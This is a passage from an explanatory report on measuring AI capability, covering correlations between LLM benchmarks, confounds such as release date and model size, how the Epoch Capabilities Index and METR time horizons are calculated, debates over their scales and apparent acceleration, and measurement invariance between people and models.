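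Some of the rest may come from a narrow choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac used no spatial tasks, and two of their tests, on European and American history, correlated at 0.97. Narrower sets of tests tend to show a stronger pattern. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the median correlation is 0.92 between 56 subjects of MMLU, a single multiple-choice exam that ranges from law to abstract algebra.

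Broader sets of benchmarks still show strong correlations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts how models rank on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test does. This makes it hard to show that mathematics tests measure a specifically mathematical ability, because they would have to correlate clearly more with each other than with other tests.

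*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. The paper treats this as a limitation of current testing, since ten benchmarks that mostly measure the same thing provide much less information than their number suggests.

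A single number can summarise each of two sets of tests well, even though the dominant factor may differ between them. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models on creative tasks in six domains and found a single creativity factor that explained 81.5% of the variance. That factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, so it was not simply general capability.

### Later models are better at everything

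Among children aged six to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release dates have a similar effect on benchmark scores. A sample of models from 2019 to 2025 contains early ones that fail almost everything and recent ones that pass almost everything, so nearly any two benchmarks will correlate.

Krakauer's data show how large this effect can be. The full set has 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but many scores are missing. Only 19 models have results on all five core benchmarks, which are MMLU, GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounts for 90% of the variance.

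Release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. Suppose it explained 60% of the variance in every benchmark and the benchmarks had nothing else in common. Any two would then correlate at 0.6, and the first component would account for 68% of the total variance. A general factor larger than the human one could therefore appear simply because developers improved all the tested abilities over time.

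To remove the trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, and the average correlation was 0.71. A model that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

The trend contributes about 0.6 to each correlation, and the remaining 40% of the variance contributes 0.4 × 0.71, or about 0.28. Together they give a correlation of 0.88, which implies that the first component explains 91% of the variance, close to the 90% that Krakauer found. The trend therefore inflates the factor but is not its only source.

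### Larger models are better at everything

Removing the effect of release date does not remove the effect of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), since a company may release a small and a large model on the same day. Kearns (2025) argues in an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that earlier studies mistook size for ability. The thesis covers 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

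The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the effect of parameter count on each task, it fell substantially, to 0.48. That is still about the average for human mental tests, and with 19 tasks it means the first component still accounts for about half the variance.

Kearns also fitted factor models. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained, and parameter count explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then fitted a version that included model size explicitly and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly from the guessing rate, then quickly, then levelling off. In this version, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the jointly explained variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by model size.

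The thesis's other results do not support that conclusion. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve without including size, the factor split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of curve was enough to split it.

A prediction test also indicates that the common factors measure much more than parameter count. Kearns left out one task at a time, fitted each method to the lowest-scoring 80% of models on that task and predicted the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 3.56 using parameter count alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using Kearns's factors. The difference between the last two could be chance, but both did far better than parameter count.

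It is also not clear that a link with size would make the factor an illusion. If larger networks are better at everything, a general ability exists and we know one of its causes. Kearns argues more convincingly that a factor score adds little if it only reflects a design choice that developers already know.

### Variants, shared data and shared targets

Most models on public leaderboards are modified copies of other models. Xie and colleagues found that major developers' official accounts had published about 2% of the 4,272 models in their sample. The rest were community versions that people made by retraining or merging a fairly small number of originals.

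Counting near-identical models as separate cases makes the evidence from benchmark correlations look stronger than it is. If a sample of 4,000 models contains 400 near-identical versions of each of ten originals, the correlation between two benchmarks effectively depends on ten independent cases. Unrelated benchmarks would then often correlate at 0.3 or more, in either direction, by chance. A formula that treated all 4,000 models as independent would put the typical chance correlation at about 0.016.

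Ilić and Gignac tried to exclude near-copies of the same model. They removed models whose scores were almost the same, then treated models of equal size as duplicates if 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other. Reassuringly, their results were very similar in samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models. But a copy with an unrelated name and slightly different scores could pass both filters, so even the 591 models are unlikely to be fully independent.

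Training data are another common influence. Developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text, which contain history, computer code and mathematics. A model that has learned more from this text will be better at all three, even if learning history does not improve its code. This resembles Thomson's account of human g, with shared training material in place of shared mental processes.

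Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors watch. If every company works to raise the same twenty scores, those scores will rise together, and the companies with the most money and staff will raise all of them furthest. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, so the public never sees the failures. Human testing has no close equivalent, because nobody designs the people who take the tests.

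### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer claims that the common factor rose and then fell. To test this, Krakauer divided the models into generations and analysed each one separately, using the core benchmarks except GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
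| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that during 2023 every company used larger networks and more data, which improved everything at once. Companies then began to specialise. Some trained models to reason at length before answering, while others concentrated on coding or on using tools such as web search.

The history is plausible, but the 92% figure comes from eight models and the 64% figure from only four. Krakauer says that four are too few for a significance test and treats the result as descriptive. Small samples also inflate the first component's share of the variance. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, that share would average about 60%, so 64% is close to what pure noise would produce. With eight models, the average would be below 50%, and 92% is far above it.

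The tests could also have caused the fall. Once leading models get nearly every question right, range restriction weakens the correlations between their scores, as it does among hired staff. Krakauer acknowledges that benchmarks become less useful for factor analysis as models approach the maximum score.

The comparison that includes GPQA Diamond is better, with seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, which corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from roughly 0.90 to 0.71. Krakauer calls this a real divergence between models, since neither period is long enough for a strong time trend. But for a single pair of benchmarks, a difference that large between two groups of seven could easily arise by chance. Averaging over ten pairs reduces this uncertainty only a little, because all ten pairs in each period use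 the same seven models.

Krakauer also removed the first component and examined what was left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer reads this as evidence of trade-offs between skills, but arithmetic alone would produce that average. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, subtracting the common component makes each model's remainders add up to about zero. A model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have a negative one on another, so the correlations have to average about −0.25.

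MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated negatively (−0.80). Some models were relatively better at hard reasoning, and others at routine calculation and coding.

Adding DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, to the analysis changed the weights in the common component, turning its direction by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer calls this the most consequential result because it means that the definition of general ability had changed. But the practical effect is tiny, because one component dominates so strongly that scores calculated with the old and new weights would correlate above 0.99.

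Krakauer's evidence is therefore compatible with some specialisation since 2024 but does not show that the general factor has collapsed. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found in a much larger sample also counts against a collapse.

### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" explanation, one ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, and raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, a model has many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for the work on each ability.

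The difference matters most for skills that nobody has tested. If the deep explanation is right, a model with a higher general score should also be better at a task its developers never considered. If the contingent explanation is right, the model may not be better at that task. Models could still improve broadly, but Epoch AI points out that this would last only as long as developers can keep paying for it.

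The history of AI has examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word in web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Those gains on tasks that nobody had trained them for individually are the best historical evidence for the deep explanation.

Some of the evidence for the contingent explanation comes from Epoch AI's analysis of the scores behind its capability index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was only slightly larger than researchers would expect in random data of the same shape. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models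 were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest came from OpenAI, hence the component's nickname, "Claudiness".

Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models of the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. We would expect this if each skill needs its own investment. But the component is borderline in size. Many models also had no score on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar cases, which may have strengthened the common component and weakened smaller ones.

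Epoch AI gives more weight to how developers spend their money. Developers invest heavily in specialised training material, including simulated workplaces for particular industries, which would be odd if improvement in one area carried over to all others. This evidence is not decisive either, because training in one simulated workplace might be an efficient way to improve performance in all of them.

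Ordinary benchmark scores look much the same under both explanations, so Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general component. The stronger the correlation, the more it would favour the deep explanation over the contingent one. But outsiders do not know what developers trained their models on, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. The choice of benchmark is also biased, because researchers pay most attention to those on which leading models do badly.

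Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They adapted three tasks from neuropsychology, which involve completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tasks correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. This seems to favour the deep explanation, although all three tasks are well known and the models' training data may include a lot about them.

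When the researchers presented the pattern task as images, scores correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence by itself. But Epoch AI's second component also distinguished vision from other abilities, which makes vision the most likely candidate for an ability that does not simply follow the general factor.

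Some uses of a single score do not depend on whether one hidden property causes a model's performance. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators can measure how broadly and reliably a model performs without assuming such a cause. An average over many tasks is a legitimate summary either way. Using that average to predict performance on a new task is harder to justify, and a good statistical fit is not enough. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined 421 model configurations and found that tests of structure and tests of prediction gave conflicting results on benchmarks of economically useful work.

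Training experiments would distinguish between the explanations more directly than further correlations would. Researchers could take identical copies of one model, train each on a different skill and then test all of them on everything. The deep explanation predicts that every copy would improve at everything, while the contingent one predicts that each would improve mainly at what it practised. Because the copies would start out the same, differences in release date, size or company budget could not produce the result.

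## How capability indexes are calculated and what their units mean

Because AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, a single number per model can predict much of its performance on each benchmark. A capability index estimates that number from the scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a prominent example, ranks models in a sensible order. It is much harder to show that a ten-point gain low on its scale represents as much progress as a ten-point gain high on it, and claims that AI progress is speeding up depend on this being true.

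### From scores to an index

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while. In data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index, GPT-4 (2023) solved 92% of GSM8K's school word problems but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a practice paper for a high-school mathematics competition. Two years later, GPT-5 solved 87% of OTIS Mock AIME and 25% of FrontierMath, a harder test. FrontierMath would have been too hard to separate the models of 2023, and GSM8K is too easy for today's. The index combines such tests into one scale with a wider range, using the scores of models that have taken more than one of them.

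The input is a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Many cells are empty. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from leaderboards, benchmark creators and the developers' own reports. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, since scores near either end reveal little about ability. The index then assumes that

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

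Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. This formula is an item response model, which gives the chance of success from ability and difficulty. Such models are usually applied to single questions, but Epoch AI applies this one to whole benchmarks. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

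The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

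Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using a Bayesian fit to find the range of values that are plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible capability values, and Epoch AI reports a 90% interval around it. The fit uses no information about release dates, companies or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all while halving every slope, leaves the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios between values are meaningless, as with temperatures in Celsius. GPT-5's value is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the current scale, but it was 46% higher on the original 2025 paper's scale,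 where GPT-5 had 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81.

### A worked example

Suppose the two anchor models take two invented benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second, while GPT-5 scores 88% and 50%.

We undo the logistic curve by taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes about 2 and 12% becomes about −2. The models are about 2 units apart on the first benchmark and their anchors are 20 points apart, so the slope is 2/20 = 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50%, so the difficulty equals its anchor, 130. The same steps give the second benchmark a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150.

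A third model takes only the first benchmark and scores 73%. The log-odds are about 1, which puts the model at 140, or 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. The formula predicts that it would score 27% on the second benchmark.

When a model's scores on two benchmarks imply different ECI values, the steeper benchmark gets more weight. For example, a score of 59% on WeirdML implies an ECI of about 150, while 48% on ARC-AGI implies 145. If the two tests are equally noisy, each one's weight is roughly proportional to its squared slope, so ARC-AGI gets about seven times the weight of WeirdML. The combined estimate is about 145.6.

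Two models and two benchmarks can't test the formula, because their four scores are just enough to determine two slopes and two difficulties. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about five scores for each of the 253 unknowns left after fixing the zero and the unit. Four fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score.

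### How well the index predicts

On average, the formula explained 71% of the variance in models' scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures compare the formula with the same scores that Ho and colleagues used to fit it, so they measure how well one number summarises those scores, which is easier than predicting scores left out of the fit.

Ho and colleagues ran a stricter test on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. They used about 60% of the models to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the time horizons of the remaining 40%. The index explained 85% of the variance, compared with 75% for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. FrontierMath explained 97%, but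 with only about ten models.

The index is clearly a better guide than a typical benchmark. But some of that 85% is due to release dates, since later models have both higher index values and longer time horizons.

Its errors also match the "Claudiness" pattern. Claude models tended to score above its predictions on a coding benchmark and below them on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. In Epoch AI's older data, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an index value of 146 and solved 10% of FrontierMath, while OpenAI's o4-mini had a lower value of 142 but solved 19%.

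The choice of benchmarks also affects what an index measures. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. An index with many mathematics tests therefore gives more weight to mathematical ability.

### The frontier and its trend

The highest value in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 belongs to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June.

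| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) are so close behind that their order is uncertain.

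Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. Models without such reasoning had advanced by 6 points a year. Extending the newer trend to early December 2026 gives about 169, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175 for the next leading model. A gain of 14 points is roughly the distance from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% on WeirdML would take two and a half years.

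### Another curve gives different gaps

The scores don't require a logistic curve. Statisticians also use the complementary log-log curve, 1 − e^(−e^x), which is S-shaped but approaches 100% faster than it leaves zero. Its mirror image, the log-log curve, does the opposite. A simpler option is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark. The table gives the gaps between them in each curve's units. The last column gives the middle model's score when the first is set at 130 and the third at 150.

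| Curve | First gap | Second gap | Middle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 140.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.64 | 0.48 | 141.4 |
| Log-log | 0.79 | 0.90 | 139.3 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.15 | 142.1 |

The scores are identical in all four rows, but progress is steady under the logistic curve, slows under the complementary log-log curve and the straight line, and speeds up under the log-log curve.

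Some of these curves fit the data almost equally well. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variance and the clipped straight line explained 86.8%.

Changing the curve has little effect on the order of the models. It also has little effect on the predicted scores, because the fit adjusts the slopes and difficulties to match. A forecast that next year's best model will score 80% on some benchmark can therefore be sound even if the distances between models are set by convention.

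The choice of curve is also unlikely to explain the jump from 6 to 14 points a year. In the example, the choice changes two equal gains of 10 into 11.4 and 8.6, or at most about 12.1 and 7.9. Lewis considers the curve a fairly minor problem because the broad picture would stay much the same. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives a similar graph, with a correlation of about 0.97.

### The case against any y-axis

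Lewis's August 2026 forum post argues more broadly that AI capability has "no good y-axis", meaning no scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of capability. A measurement has to connect to the trait it measures, and that trait has to connect to what people care about. Loose connections are enough for ranking. For example, somebody who beats you on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. But both connections have to be almost exact before the size of a difference in the measurement shows the size of the difference in what people care about. A stopwatch measures a footballer's speed on a ratio scale, yet a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

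The argument builds on Joel Michell's objection that psychologists assume abilities are quantities without testing the assumption. An item response model builds in this assumption because its curve determines the intervals. Michell also noticed that the model can estimate distances only because people sometimes fail easy questions and pass hard ones. If each question were so precise that everyone above a certain ability passed it and everyone below failed, someone who passed ten questions would rank above someone who passed nine, but the results would not show how far apart the ninth and tenth questions were.

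Lewis doubts this puzzle is fatal. If the chance of success really rises gradually with ability, a question with a gradual curve carries more information than one with a sharp threshold. The puzzle applies mainly if the gradual rise is just noise in the test.

The Rasch model is a version of the formula with better-founded intervals. It gives every test the same slope, so one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. On the ECI, however, ten points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Developers of an index could select benchmarks with equal slopes, and Lewis accepts that this might produce a true interval scale. But its unit would describe the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and how those odds relate to capability would still be unknown.

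Epoch AI agrees that a single ECI value means nothing by itself. But it says that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in the slope of the trend means progress has sped up or slowed down. Other things people care about may not increase linearly with ECI.

In the best available check on "impressive", the scale didn't match people's impressions. Ho and colleagues' method made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel gradual, or that sparse data made the older estimates unreliable. Either explanation could be true, but if people's impressions can't count against the scale, it is hard to see what "equally impressive" adds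 to the formula.

Lewis's argument is much weaker against claims about the scores themselves. "The frontier is rising by 14 points a year" implies specific test results that can be checked. Lewis also allows that AI measurement might improve as thermometers did. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and physicists gradually refined both the instruments and the theory of heat. But those thermometers at least roughly agreed on the size of a change, whereas the two most popular graphs of AI progress have different shapes, with the ECI rising in a straight line and time horizons rising exponentially.

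### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, created the time horizon to express capability in a familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks. It ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a logistic curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

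This is almost the ECI's formula again, as Lewis notes:

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

In METR's method, the logarithm of the model's time horizon, h, takes the place of the ECI's capability term, and the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, t, takes the place of difficulty. One difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while the ECI infers it from AI models' scores.

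If a model has a two-hour horizon and α is 1 for each doubling of task length, it completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 73% of one-hour tasks and 88% of half-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon, which for this model would be about 46 minutes.

Logarithms explain why the two graphs have different shapes. If capability, log h, rises by one doubling a year, the horizon goes from two hours to four, eight and sixteen. The graph curves steeply upwards when drawn in hours, but it is a straight line like the ECI's when drawn in doublings. When Epoch AI launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling. At that rate, 14 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 months.

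Doubling the time horizon does not necessarily double capability, even though time has a true zero and a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 293 minutes, with its successor Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the update would be about 40% as big as all that earlier progress, which is still hard to believe.

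Lewis suggests that the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder, so steady gains in a model's ability appear as repeated doublings in the length of task it can complete. Psychologists find that completion times spread out multiplicatively, with one person taking several times as long as another. On tasks from METR's code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired for timing. Whether a task counts as a "two-hour task" therefore depends on the kind of person doing it.

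That is a good reason not to read hours as amounts of capability, but it doesn't show that doublings are equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling adds the same difficulty. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model in the easier range would seem to leap ahead after only a modest improvement.

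### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Both the ECI and time horizons suggest that AI progress sped up. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast as before. Time horizons went from doubling every seven months to every four, which is 1.75 times as fast. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* uses the ECI as a sanity check on the time-horizon trend and describes the match as reassuring.

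The index alone provides moderate statistical evidence of an acceleration. Ho and colleagues looked for accelerations of at least twofold, and the one they found was just under that. Their method also detected an acceleration, on average, in 38% of simulated histories that had none. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

Lewis suggests that the benchmarks changed while the pace of progress stayed the same. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the benchmarks change as the models do. From 2024 they produced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding these to an index gives more weight to what the new models do best. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The formula can correct for this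 if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which Lewis doubts.

The time horizon may contain a similar join between two kinds of task. METR's suite combines very short software actions with much longer tasks, and a long task resembles a chain of short ones. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step chain 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 67% of the time. Small improvements on each step would then produce larger improvements on long tasks. The apparent speed-up begins at a total score of about 25%, which is roughly the point where models have completed the short tasks.

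WeirdML provides some support, since it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and shows no acceleration. An index of mathematics benchmarks does show acceleration, though most of those tests date from 2024 or later. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. A real acceleration could have produced the same pattern, and older benchmarks may have shallow slopes because most models in the data score near the maximum on them.

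The argument weakens the claim that two independent measures agree, because the same shift towards reasoning tasks could have affected both. It doesn't rule out a real acceleration, which would be unsurprising after a major change in training methods. It would be better to run models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed set of tests, with a wide range of difficulty and similar slopes, than to compare the existing graphs.

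### Running out of tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

 

Horizon estimates depend more on details of the analysis because so few tasks are beyond the models' reach. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve-fitting that reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less.

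The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The trend would be wrong if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out.

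Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR extended its task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update of 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about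 a working week.

Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Such tasks are also harder to score, because METR needs people to judge the results. A week-long horizon on software tasks therefore may not apply to choosing research directions, even when that work also takes a person a week.

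## Measuring people and AI systems on several scales

One scale can rank AI models fairly well, but it doesn't work for people and models together. Some benchmarks have been easy for people and hard for models, and others the reverse, so no single order of difficulty fits both. Researchers have therefore begun to give each test-taker several scores. These profiles can predict results better than a single score, but ordinary benchmark data can support only a few separate scales.

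### Why one scale fails

On GPQA Diamond's four-option science questions, people who had or were working towards PhDs in other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. The best model had reached 95% by August 2026. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, used to show the opposite pattern. The average human test-taker solved 60% of the puzzles, while OpenAI's o3 solved 3%, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025).

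On Epoch AI's scale, a test's difficulty is the ability needed to score 50% on it. If a person scores above 50% on the puzzles and below 50% on the science questions, their ability must lie between the two difficulties, so the science questions are harder. If an AI model does the opposite, the puzzles must be harder. These two conclusions contradict each other, and changing the slopes or using a different rising curve doesn't fix that.

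The ranking of people and AI systems can reverse even between two versions of one task. Haznitrama and colleagues report that people solve 81% of abstract pattern puzzles presented as images, but only 43% of a version written in symbols. The ten AI models they tested tended to do better on the written version. The 43% comes from nine people and the 81% from an earlier study, so the size of the gap between the two human scores is uncertain.

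Their box-searching task shows a similar contrast between people, who mainly had trouble remembering information, and models, which had trouble using information in front of them. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they had a record of their earlier moves. Several models scored near zero on the hard image version even with that record, and GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the images.

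*Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, an early attempt by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab to add people to Epoch AI's scale, kept a single scale. When the lab rebuilt Epoch's index in 2026, it avoided the contradiction by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. "Domain expert level" on such a scale means only that a model matches experts' accuracy on the remaining closed-ended tasks.

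### When a test measures the same thing in two groups

Before comparing two groups on a trait, researchers need to know that the test measures the same trait in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use William Meredith's definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

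Here X is a test-taker's set of answers, ξ is the latent trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of answers. The equation means that once we know someone's level of the trait, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers. Suppose two pupils are equally good at mathematics, but one is still learning English and scores lower on a test full of word problems. The test violates measurement invariance because it partly measures English. A difference between the groups' average scores is not a violation by itself, since one group may know more mathematics.

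In the simplest model, the score on each item is an intercept, plus a loading times the trait, plus noise. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.5 for both people and AI systems, but an intercept of 1 for people and 2 for AI systems. If a person and an AI system both have a trait level of 4, the person will score 3 on average and the AI system will score 4. This item meets a weaker condition, metric invariance, which requires only equal loadings. One more unit of the trait adds half a point in either group, so gains are comparable. But anyone who compares the two scores directly will wrongly conclude that the AI system has more of the trait.

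Researchers usually check for invariance by estimating the intercepts and loadings separately in each group and testing whether they differ by more than chance. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) proposes the simpler check of estimating each item's difficulty in each group and correlating the two lists. In simulations, the correlation stayed high when one group was more able than the other. It fell when the researchers swapped the difficulties of some items between the groups, even when the groups had similar ability.

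The best-documented failures come from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models answered a standard questionnaire on five personality traits. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted answers by up to 1.5 points. Their answers also did not group into the five traits as people's answers do.

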